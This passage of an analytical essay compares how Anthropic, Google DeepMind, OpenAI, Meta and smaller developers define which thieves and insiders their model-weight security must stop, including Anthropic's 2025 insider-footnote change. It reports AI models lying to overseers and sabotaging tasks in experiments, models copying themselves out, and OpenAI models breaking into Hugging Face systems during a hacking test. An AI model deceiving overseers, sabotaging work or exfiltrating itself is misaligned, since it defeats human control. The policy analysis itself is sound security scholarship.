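A state that gains nothing from the model could still pass it, deliberately or not, to someone who does. It might share the weights with an armed group it sponsors, lose them to another hacker, or employ someone who posts them online. The people who then get the weights could be the novices that ASL-3 is meant to stop. The clause on the excluded groups considers only those groups' own ability to do harm.

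States have reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves. It is worth more if rivals lack it, a leak could expose the theft, and few governments want to make it easier for terrorists to build biological weapons. Anthropic also made a more general argument in May 2025, when it excluded more insiders from the standard. Its main worry about weapons at this level was that many people would use an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft.

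Later events partly support this. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude without those filters and didn't need to steal anything to use it. But Anthropic can cut off contractors and repair filters, whereas it can't recall weights that have leaked from a state. The argument therefore holds only if every state that steals the weights keeps its copy secret.

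The list of attackers in scope suggests that Anthropic considered more than how much additional harm each could do with the model. That criterion alone would have given it little reason to include corporate espionage teams, since a rival technology company has no obvious wish to build a nerve agent and already employs plenty of scientists. Presumably Anthropic also considered which attackers it could realistically stop.

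### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of the standard

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, and the company could no longer rule out that it had. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, so the standard it applied still excluded states that targeted the company.

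The report describes the excluded attackers more broadly than the policy does, as "nation-state attackers" and all "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", a term for skilled, well-resourced groups that pursue a target for a long time. This wording would exclude a criminal group at that level even if it were not one of the ten. An appendix reprints the policy's narrower wording, which presumably takes precedence.

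Anthropic considered six ways to attack the weights: through employees' devices, through suppliers' software, by physical intrusion, through its cloud systems, by expanding limited access into wider access, and by copying the data out. It added more than 100 controls and described a few. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review, and Claude helps check routine ones.

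Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual measure. A cap on how fast data can leave the servers gives defenders time to notice a theft. If the weights fill one terabyte and the cap is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than eleven days. The cap would slow a state as much as a criminal gang. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

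These measures are credible defences against the groups in scope, but the report gives little evidence of how well they worked. At Anthropic's request, outside auditors examined an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also ran simulated attacks but reported no success rates. Security staff made up 5.2 percent of employees, just inside the 5 to 10 percent range anticipated in the policy. Anthropic's list of remaining tasks included reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls.

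### The list after February 2026

Anthropic removed the list of groups when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mentions the list only in changelog entries about earlier versions. Anthropic instead promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and describes their security component as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats both phrases. Readers can still trace the old list through a link to the May 2025 announcement.

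A promise to maintain protections differs from a promise to stop particular attackers, because a company can keep every control it had in 2025 and still become vulnerable to criminals if they improve, perhaps with the help of AI. The old standard would have required Anthropic to respond to that change. The new one requires measures that are "equally or more robust", which a strict reader could take to mean robust against today's criminals, but Anthropic no longer says so explicitly.

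The closest thing to a list of attackers to defend against at this level is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will. Under the recommendation, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and "relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. The suggested security measures are precautions against "opportunistic theft". The recommendation doesn't mention organised cybercrime groups or corporate espionage teams, which were both on the old list and can be large and patient.

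Anthropic explained that lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future models, and that it preferred to specify what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address. That reason for dropping a list of controls hardly justifies dropping a list of attackers, which would have identified the actors to address.

By August 2026, Anthropic was describing attackers in different terms. The Next Web quotes a passage about the contractors in which the company wrote that many vendors' screening could not stop "even CB-1 threat actors". The label seems to classify people by the chemical or biological weapons they might make, not by how they might break in or which government might be helping them.

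## Employees and other insiders

An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access who misuses it, alone or for someone else. US government definitions are broader. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from 2012 that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes an official who carelessly leaves secret files on a train as well as a spy. AI developers' rules on insiders mostly address deliberate theft.

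An insider can be either a state or a non-state attacker. In one American case that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, locked the city out of parts of its network without the backing of any government. In another, Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to Moscow and hid it for decades. Both men misused access that their employers had given them, and the misuse alone would not necessarily have shown whether a government was behind it.

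A state that wants a model's weights can bribe, blackmail or threaten an engineer who already works with them. A policy that doesn't cover "state-compromised" insiders therefore leaves out a route to the weights as well as a kind of attacker. Criminals and rival companies can use the same route, and a control such as requiring a second person's approval works much the same whoever recruited the engineer. State backing still matters, because an intelligence service can train the engineer, supply equipment and perhaps recruit the second person too.

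### The footnote Anthropic changed in May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 list put employees in scope, with an exception in a footnote. The exception was narrow in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), but the company widened it six weeks later.

| | Version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic would address | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
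| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | All sophisticated ones, and all compromised by a state |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has, or can request, access to systems that process weights |

Under version 2.2, a "basic" insider is someone without persistent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so a former professional hacker who works in Anthropic's legal department and has no such access is a basic insider.

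The definitions also overlap. An engineer who is entitled to request access but has not yet done so fits both, although Anthropic presumably meant to exclude that engineer. The company had planned since October 2024 to replace standing access to the weights with temporary permissions. The more it did so, the more of its trusted staff would fall into the overlap, as people who "can request" access.

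Anthropic described version 2.2 in its public log as a "minor revision". Three hypothetical thieves show what it changed.

| Thief | Covered by version 2.1? | Covered by version 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson with no access to systems that process weights, acting alone | Yes | Yes |
| A research engineer who can request access, acting alone | Yes | No |
| The same engineer, working for a foreign intelligence service | No, if "highly sophisticated"; otherwise unclear | No |

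A salesperson at Anthropic has to get past the defences around the model weights much as an outsider would, though she starts with a company laptop, a badge and colleagues who trust her. If she steals an engineer's password and copies the weights, Anthropic has failed to meet the security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But if a foreign intelligence service pays her to do it, the standard doesn't cover the theft, even though her access and method are the same.

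The insider whose status clearly changed between versions 2.1 and 2.2 is an engineer acting alone, perhaps for money or because he believes the model should be public. Version 2.1 explicitly excluded only insiders working for a state, though its promise to address "most" insider risk left some room to argue that it excluded him too. Version 2.2 excludes him because of his access.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy was unclear about whether the company had to defend against an insider working for a foreign intelligence service. A footnote excluded him only if he was highly sophisticated, a term it left undefined. But the main text of both versions 2.1 and 2.2 excluded states that target Anthropic, and gave "insider compromise" as an example of how they might do so. Version 2.2 removed the inconsistency by excluding every insider compromised by a state.

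It is less clear whether the policy covers a criminal gang that bribes the engineer. The gang is in scope and the engineer isn't, and the policy doesn't specify which of them counts as the attacker.

### Eight days before activation

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, eight days after the change took effect. *Activating ASL3 Protections* described the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". An engineer who steals the weights for himself is a non-state attacker and, by the company's own definition, a sophisticated insider, but the standard no longer covered him. The announcement did not mention this, though the fuller report published with it listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

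The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its own requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many employees could access them. He thought the phrase might exclude a large share of the technical staff if it covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

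He also suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic had reached that point with Claude Opus 4 before May 14, and its defences met only the new standard, it would have been out of compliance until the footnote changed. Greenblatt acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. The timing is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

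Greenblatt credited Anthropic with publishing its changes and the reasons for them, and he thought other companies had made weaker security commitments. Part of his complaint was that outsiders could not check.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3. For chemical and biological weapons, it argued that jailbreaks were a more likely route than theft, and that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

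The strength of that last point depends on how many people have access, which Anthropic did not say. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 2 percent a year with 20 people and about 18 percent with 200. Most thieves would probably not hand the model to would-be terrorists, which supports Anthropic's view that theft adds little to this risk. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to that view, but warned that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that copies could then spread widely.

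Anthropic argued that the main danger from models that can automate an entry-level researcher's work was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. Yet at that threshold its policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights. It is unclear why the company required the standard if theft hardly mattered there.

Greenblatt thought that theft mattered a great deal at this threshold, because a less careful developer or a hostile government could use the model to speed up its own AI research. He also pointed out that Anthropic's policy required nothing stronger than ASL-3 until a model reached the next threshold, and he estimated that AI might be speeding up research about fivefold by then. The second argument is better, though it concerns future models more than Opus 4.

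### What the exclusion means for outside attackers

Hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised crime if its security could not withstand attacks by its own employees. A criminal group that controls an engineer's laptop can try much of what the engineer could do.

However, a gang that hijacks an employee's account may lack the physical security key that Anthropic requires for access to the weights, and its reason for requesting access may sound odd to the colleague who has to approve it. A determined engineer has the key, a plausible reason and possibly a friend who approves requests without reading them closely. A developer could therefore stop most hijacked accounts but not the engineer, though stopping the engineer may be only slightly harder.

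The approval rule also gives some protection against the engineer, because it applies to exactly the people version 2.2 excludes. Anthropic also listed coercion of employees among the attacks it had considered. Under the footnote, the company no longer promised to stop these insiders, but it kept trying to make theft harder for them.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that full protection might require an office with no internet connection, where a randomly chosen colleague would inspect all code and commands for unusual work with the weights. Such rules would slow research, which may be why Anthropic preferred to postpone them.

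Greenblatt raised another problem with the exclusion. Employees who understand security can judge a company's defences by asking how they would steal the weights. Once the company no longer promises in its policy to stop them, an employee who finds an easy way to steal the weights has less basis for complaining that the company is breaking its rules.

### Insiders in other policies and in the EU's Code

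RAND's scale puts insiders in the same category as ten-person crime syndicates, so a developer that promises SL3 promises to resist both. Anthropic's ASL-3, as amended, covers insiders less fully than SL3 does. Google's "Security Level 2+" and the White House commitments of 2023 also cover insiders. Of these standards, only ASL-3 bases its coverage on whether the insider has access to systems that process weights.

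The European Union sets out more detailed measures in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which describes how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a developer following the Code must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

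The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have or "might reasonably obtain" access to the weights of unreleased models, and on people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. Companies must train staff to recognise and report insider threats, limit how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface, and periodically test the integrity of their personnel.

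These duties apply most to the people whom Anthropic's footnote excluded. The Code would require a background check for the research engineer, but probably not for the salesperson. A check at hiring can't show whether a foreign intelligence service will recruit the engineer three years later, and the Code doesn't specify how good the integrity tests must be, so he could still steal the weights from a developer that had carried out every measure.

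The Code also mentions contractors, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 list refers only to "internal employees". In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at firms that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets software use a model directly. The Next Web reports that they used models outside their assigned work, and that for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters to block dangerous biology requests. These contractors were insiders in the ordinary sense, but they misused the models without taking any weights, and the ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent the theft of weights.

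Many companies had some relevant practices before the Code was final. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages from companies' public documents to measures in the Code's third draft. Such a comparison can show where companies' promises overlap with the Code, but not how well a company vets its engineers.

### A recommendation to restrain the chief executive

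Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer divides insiders into basic and sophisticated. For its highest capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain a significantly greater ability to cause a catastrophe. A developer reaches this threshold when its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress.

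The recommended controls should restrain everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. The 2025 footnote did the opposite, since greater access took a person out of its scope. The harm has also changed. A chief executive has little need to steal a model that the company already runs for its own use, but could use internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, or secretly have the model altered.

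Such controls may be hard to enforce, since a chief executive can usually overrule or dismiss the people who run them. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. The board and a separate trust receive the reports, and some reports require outside review, which provides a partial check.

The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other developers do not. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders. These searches could expose an executive who misuses a model, if someone else sees the alert and can act on it.

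### AI models as insiders

In Anthropic's plan, "insiders" means "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The EU's Code likewise counts theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat. It calls for developers to isolate models from other systems and to check training data for signs of tampering.

In a memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models can be insider threats. They define an insider as an entity with authorised access whose actions can cause damage, intentionally or not. AI models have such access because they now work on classified American military networks. In experiments, models have also lied to the people overseeing them and sabotaged tasks. However, most US rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not apply to a model. Pistillo and colleagues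 recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously and limiting the damage they could do.

The memo acknowledges that misbehaviour in a deliberately adversarial experiment doesn't show that a model will behave the same way in ordinary use. But it overstates the similarity when it calls AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones. A company can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which it can't do with an engineer. However, thousands of copies of one model may share the same flaw, whereas employees rarely all turn dishonest at once.

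A model that causes harm because its training went wrong is neither a state nor a non-state attacker in the usual sense. But if a foreign intelligence service had tampered with its training data, the model would be much like an employee the service had recruited. The developer might be unable to tell whether the model had been tampered with or its training had simply gone wrong.

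## Attackers covered by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers

Other developers are less specific about which attackers they defend against than Anthropic was in its ASL-3 list. Google uses numbered security levels, OpenAI mostly requires security controls, and Meta promises to protect its weights without specifying from whom. Some smaller companies briefly name a type of attacker.

### Google's numbered levels

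The current version of the framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. It recommends a RAND-based security level for each of five capability thresholds.

Three of the thresholds cover misuse that could add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model reaches one if it could help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other two cover major cyberattacks and systematic manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for all three. Its extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced" non-state outsiders may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, 24-hour incident response and searches of training data for signs of tampering.

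Google doesn't define "well-resourced", but the term seems to include the ten-person gang in RAND's OC3 class, which surely has the resources to qualify. However, the "2+" label suggests that Google aims lower than SL3. The suggested measures also include exercises that imitate advanced persistent threats, which are usually states, so Google may practise against attackers that it doesn't promise to stop.

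Google argues that the people who would gain most from using the model to make weapons are unlikely to pose as great a threat to its weights as an OC3 group. This is convincing if the people who steal the model are also the ones who make the weapons. But a skilled gang with no interest in weapons could steal the model and sell it to someone who wants to make them, and Google warns that a leak could be highly damaging.

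For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still thinks higher security is "likely not warranted", because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm, and stronger security would slow innovation. Anthropic drew a similar boundary for a different reason. It left targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 because it expected states to gain little from the model.

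Google's argument depends on how fast defenders can react. A browser maker can release a fix within days, but a hospital or water utility may run old software for years. Defenders also may not know that a state has the model. Google expects harm from manipulation to build slowly enough for society to respond, though it calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

Google recommends more protection for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 once a model's use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and SL4 once a model can do the work of any Google team improving AI at roughly the same cost. Of the levels Google recommends, only SL4 is meant to defend against leading state services. Google accepts the drawbacks of SL4 because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far stronger ones quickly.

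Google stops at SL3 for the earlier research threshold partly because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with its own tools and working methods, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief. That seems right for a criminal group, but a rival AI company or a state with its own AI laboratory might already have similar tools.

### Whether Google has promised these levels

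Google recommends each security level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and it expects the recommendations to do little good unless everyone follows them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes Google's position in stronger terms, as a commitment to a higher security standard for misuse risks.

Google commits to accepting the risk of developing a model further or deploying it only if it finds that the security reaches the recommended level or is otherwise adequate, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This applies even to models that Google never releases, and it covers tampering as well as theft. Google notes that the same protections also guard against a model copying itself out of the company.

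The comparison with other companies can become circular. Suppose Google and a rival each have a model that can automate their researchers, and both protect it at SL2. If both followed Google's policy, each could call its security adequate because it matched the other's. Google's argument has some merit, since a thief who wants such a model can steal the less protected one. But it applies only while the companies' models are about equally capable. A developer that is clearly ahead has no comparable model to cite, so it would need another reason to accept less than SL4.

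The recommendations have become stricter. In February 2025, version 2.0 introduced a recommended security level for each threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 raised the recommended level for the misuse thresholds to SL2+, to protect against non-state actors and insiders, according to Google. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, and for models capable enough to start evading human control. Google recommends no security level for these lower thresholds and only has to judge the protection adequate.

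### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI defines High and Critical capability levels. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

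OpenAI requires "security controls meeting High standard" for a model rated High in any area, and describes illustrative controls in an appendix. This requirement replaced a looser promise from December 2023 to tailor security appropriately to prevent the theft of high-risk models.

OpenAI mentions novices, experts and non-state actors, but as people who might misuse a model rather than steal it. At the High level in biology, OpenAI is concerned about more frequent terrorism by non-state actors. That doesn't establish which thieves its security should stop, because a terrorist could get the model from a far more skilled hacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argued that OpenAI should specify which actors it planned to resist and which it did not.

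Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published version 2. OpenAI decides what the standard contains, so it can choose which attackers to plan for. To resume work, it must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development.

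That requirement could be stricter than an explicit list. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, regardless of who causes it. If a state could steal a Critical model and use it to shut down another country's power grid, OpenAI has arguably not minimised the risk until it can stop that state. The same argument could not be made under Anthropic's old list, which expressly excluded states that target the company. However, OpenAI's leaders decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee, and they could judge the theft too unlikely to matter.

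### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

OpenAI first applied the Critical level to Astra, a model it was preparing to release in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it wrote that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

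OpenAI introduced stronger protection and encryption for model weights, isolated testing environments, and tighter limits on network access. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let other work continue. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still paused. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

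Many of these measures responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI designed its network so that compromising one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. This should also make it harder for a human intruder to copy files out, although a person can try other routes, such as stealing a laptop or bribing an employee.

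OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) concluded that Astra had reached Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI named two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. It did not list theft of the weights, even though a thief could run Astra without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI had built against both dangers. OpenAI had strengthened its protection of the weights a few weeks earlier, but none of the three announcements specifies which thieves the new protections should stop. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

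### OpenAI's list for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still bases its own approach to the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

The security section of OpenAI's newer framework lists controls. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, and limits how fast staff can use the interfaces that reach the weights. It screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and restricts running models' outgoing connections by default. Outside assessors test its defences. Insiders are the only attackers named in the section, as in the White House commitments of 2023.

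OpenAI calls this document a public summary of the fuller framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. Developers following the Code have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, so the fuller framework may well name them. Outsiders with only the summary can check whether OpenAI claims to encrypt its weights, but not whether it expects encryption and the other controls to stop an attack by a state.

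The summary also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI counts risks from the "storage" of its models as well as their use. A strict reader could conclude that OpenAI must consider any theft that might lead to such harm, whoever the thief is. But OpenAI promises only "appropriate" security measures, so it could accept this reading and still decide that full protection against states would be disproportionate.

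### Meta's qualified promise

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, dated April 7, 2026, covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of these areas. It rates a model Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it would make possible a catastrophe that was not possible before and Meta can't reduce that risk.

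Meta promises baseline protection against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors" for all models it releases under the framework. That phrase covers everyone from a single employee to a foreign military, but baseline controls need not stop all of them.

For a High model, Meta will start procedures for tighter access and stronger security "to prevent their tampering or exfiltration". For a Critical model, it will do so only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Taken literally, this is a firmer promise about the less dangerous model. Meta probably didn't intend this, and may have added the qualification because a Critical model is more expensive to protect. But if a spy stole a Critical model, Meta could say that the necessary defences would have cost too much. It couldn't use that excuse for a High model, although it could point out that it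 had only promised to start procedures.

Meta writes that the access limits needed to protect a Critical model are incompatible with active development, because developers have to work with the model. It will therefore continue development only if other safeguards reduce the risk to the Moderate level. This condition may protect against theft better than Meta's security promise does, because it arguably requires Meta to stop work if a state could steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it, even when better security is not commercially practicable. Meta's definition of Critical supports this reading for chemical and biological weapons, since it includes dangers that arise from stolen weights before a model is deployed.

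Meta also says it considered "both state and non-state actors", as it did in its earlier framework. The phrase refers to people who might use a model to cause harm, and doesn't commit Meta to protecting its model weights from either group.

Meta's first version dates from February 2025. The new one lowers the threshold for a High rating, from a model that uniquely makes a catastrophe possible to one that substantially contributes to it. More models should therefore need stronger security. But Meta also softened the consequences of a rating. The response to a Critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Under the first version, Meta would not release a model rated High, but it can now deploy one once safeguards have reduced the risk.

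### Models whose weights anyone can download

Meta and several other developers sometimes publish the weights of their models. Nobody needs to steal a published model, so a promise to prevent theft no longer helps protect it. The remaining concern is misuse, and those capable of it include every state and criminal group with suitable computers.

Security still matters before publication, because a developer may find in testing that a model it planned to publish is dangerous and decide to keep it private. That decision does little good if someone has already copied the weights. Meta lets the security of models rated Moderate or lower depend on how it plans to release them, so an early underestimate could leave a dangerous model poorly protected. Its testing rules reduce this risk for cyberattacks. If a model solves at least 75 percent of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with ten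 attempts at each, Meta provisionally treats it as High until it finishes harder tests.

Tampering also remains a threat, because an insider who secretly altered the weights just before publication could affect everyone who downloaded them. Meta and Google both cover tampering, which a promise limited to theft would not.

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta therefore tests models it might publish against adversaries who can retrain them. It also trains the models on dangerous subjects itself, to estimate how capable they could become. These tests matter because ordinary refusal tests are weak evidence of an open model's safety. For example, Meta's illustrative standard for one biology test requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the time under typical attacks. Meeting that standard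 would provide little assurance if a downloader could quickly remove the refusals.

A developer that publishes weights responsibly has to consider a wider set of attackers than one that keeps them secret. It can't exclude intelligence services just because they are hard to stop, since publishing the weights gives them the model. It has to show that the model would add little to what they and everyone else can already do, or that the benefits of publication outweigh the danger. Google's framework explicitly allows publication on the second ground, even for a model that would otherwise need SL4.

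### Similar words with different effects

The table compares the current wording of the three companies' frameworks.

| Developer and version | Attackers covered | Trigger | Conditions | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.1 (April 2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders | Severe misuse of a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Recommended; other security may be adequate | "Security level 2+" |
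| Google, 3.1 | Crime syndicates or insiders (from RAND's SL3) | Model substantially speeds up AI progress | As above | "Security level 3" |
| Google, 3.1 | Most standard operations by leading state services (from RAND's SL4) | Model automates any team improving AI | As above; Google says the whole field must adopt it | "Security level 4" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | No class of thief specified | High capability | Controls follow an illustrative appendix | "security controls meeting High standard" |
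| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No class of thief specified | Critical capability | Halt lasts until OpenAI specifies suitable controls | "halt further development" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Insiders; no outsider named | Models covered by California or EU rules | Measures must be appropriate | "appropriate security mitigations" |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Insiders and outsiders of any kind | Release under the framework | A baseline of controls | "internal and external threat actors" |
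| Meta, 2 | No class specified | High risk | None on cost or feasibility | "prevent their tampering or exfiltration" |
| Meta, 2 | No class specified | Critical risk | Only what is feasible and practicable | "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

OpenAI and Meta both use the labels "High" and "Critical", but with different consequences. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate controls, while Meta can continue if it judges the catastrophic risk acceptable. "High" also differs, because an OpenAI model can be rated High for speeding up OpenAI's research, before anyone considers deploying it.

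OpenAI and Google also differ in how they secure models that can help with AI research. OpenAI requires the same High security for a model that greatly helps its researchers as for one that helps novices make known biological weapons. Google raises its recommendation from SL2+ to SL3 when a model substantially accelerates AI progress. Although the two research thresholds are not identical, a company could meet OpenAI's standard without defending against the attackers that Google's recommendation covers.

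Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals one model each from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and each model can find and exploit unknown flaws in popular software. Google would have followed its security recommendation for models with cyberattack capabilities if its security met SL2+, because that level does not cover attacks by states. OpenAI would have followed its rule for a High model if it had the required controls. Meta would arguably have broken its promise to prevent the theft of a High model, because that promise has no exception for states. Few security experts would conclude from Meta's broader promise that it is the best protected of the three.

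### Smaller developers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) has one of the shortest definitions. The company's security should prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The phrase sounds like Google's "well-resourced" non-state actors, but motivation concerns how badly someone wants the model, while resources concern what they can spend. A determined student fits xAI's description and not Google's.

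xAI's phrase also has no upper limit, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 list excluded about ten non-state groups. A private group with a billion dollars and a strong wish to steal xAI's model is still a motivated non-state actor, so xAI's short phrase arguably covers more than Anthropic's detailed list did. A group that works for a government would be harder to place.

Microsoft's 2025 framework covers most cybercrime groups and insiders once the company rates a model high-risk. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, wrote in 2024 that it would make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors and eventually for states. G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates, mentioned state-sponsored groups, organised criminals and terrorists in 2025. These companies are easier to hold to account than Meta in one respect, because an investigator who identifies a thief can check whether the company's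 commitment covered that type of attacker.

In their 2025 frameworks, Amazon and Cohere instead relied mainly on controls such as encryption and strict access management, and NVIDIA planned to limit access to a frontier model's weights to essential staff. None of the three distinguished outside attackers it would stop from those it would not. Such a company can comply with its framework even if an amateur steals its weights by a route the controls don't cover.

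### What METR's count leaves out

METR found in December 2025 that eleven of twelve frameworks, all but Naver's, addressed the security of model weights. It had also compared twelve frameworks that March, up from three in its first study, so the number did not grow during the rest of the year.

The count shows that companies widely accept weight security as part of AI safety, but not that they agree on how much security is enough. METR defines the category as measures to keep unauthorised actors from getting the weights, which includes both a limit on staff access and a plan to resist an intelligence service. It counts frameworks that make security a firm duty, frameworks that recommend it and frameworks that plan it for future models. By late 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published new versions of their frameworks, so three of the twelve in the December comparison were out of date.

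None of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison came from a Chinese developer, although three Chinese developers had signed the Seoul commitments. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attackers any Chinese company plans to stop. Other leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models, so thieves have little reason to steal those models. These developers still have unreleased models, which they can protect without publishing a framework.

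## Pledges to defend against states once models become more capable

Some developers don't currently promise to defend against state attackers but plan to do so once their models become more dangerous. Such a deferred pledge has four parts. The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force, usually a model reaching a capability threshold. The promised level of defence determines which attackers the company must then be able to stop. The conditions release the company from the duty, for example if its rivals don't do the same. The consequence is what the company must do if the trigger occurs before its defences are ready.

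A weakness in one part of a pledge can make the other three ineffective. For example, a developer could promise to stop every intelligence service in the world, and to shut down if it can't, but define the trigger so narrowly that no model ever reaches it.

### ASL-4, the standard Anthropic never specified

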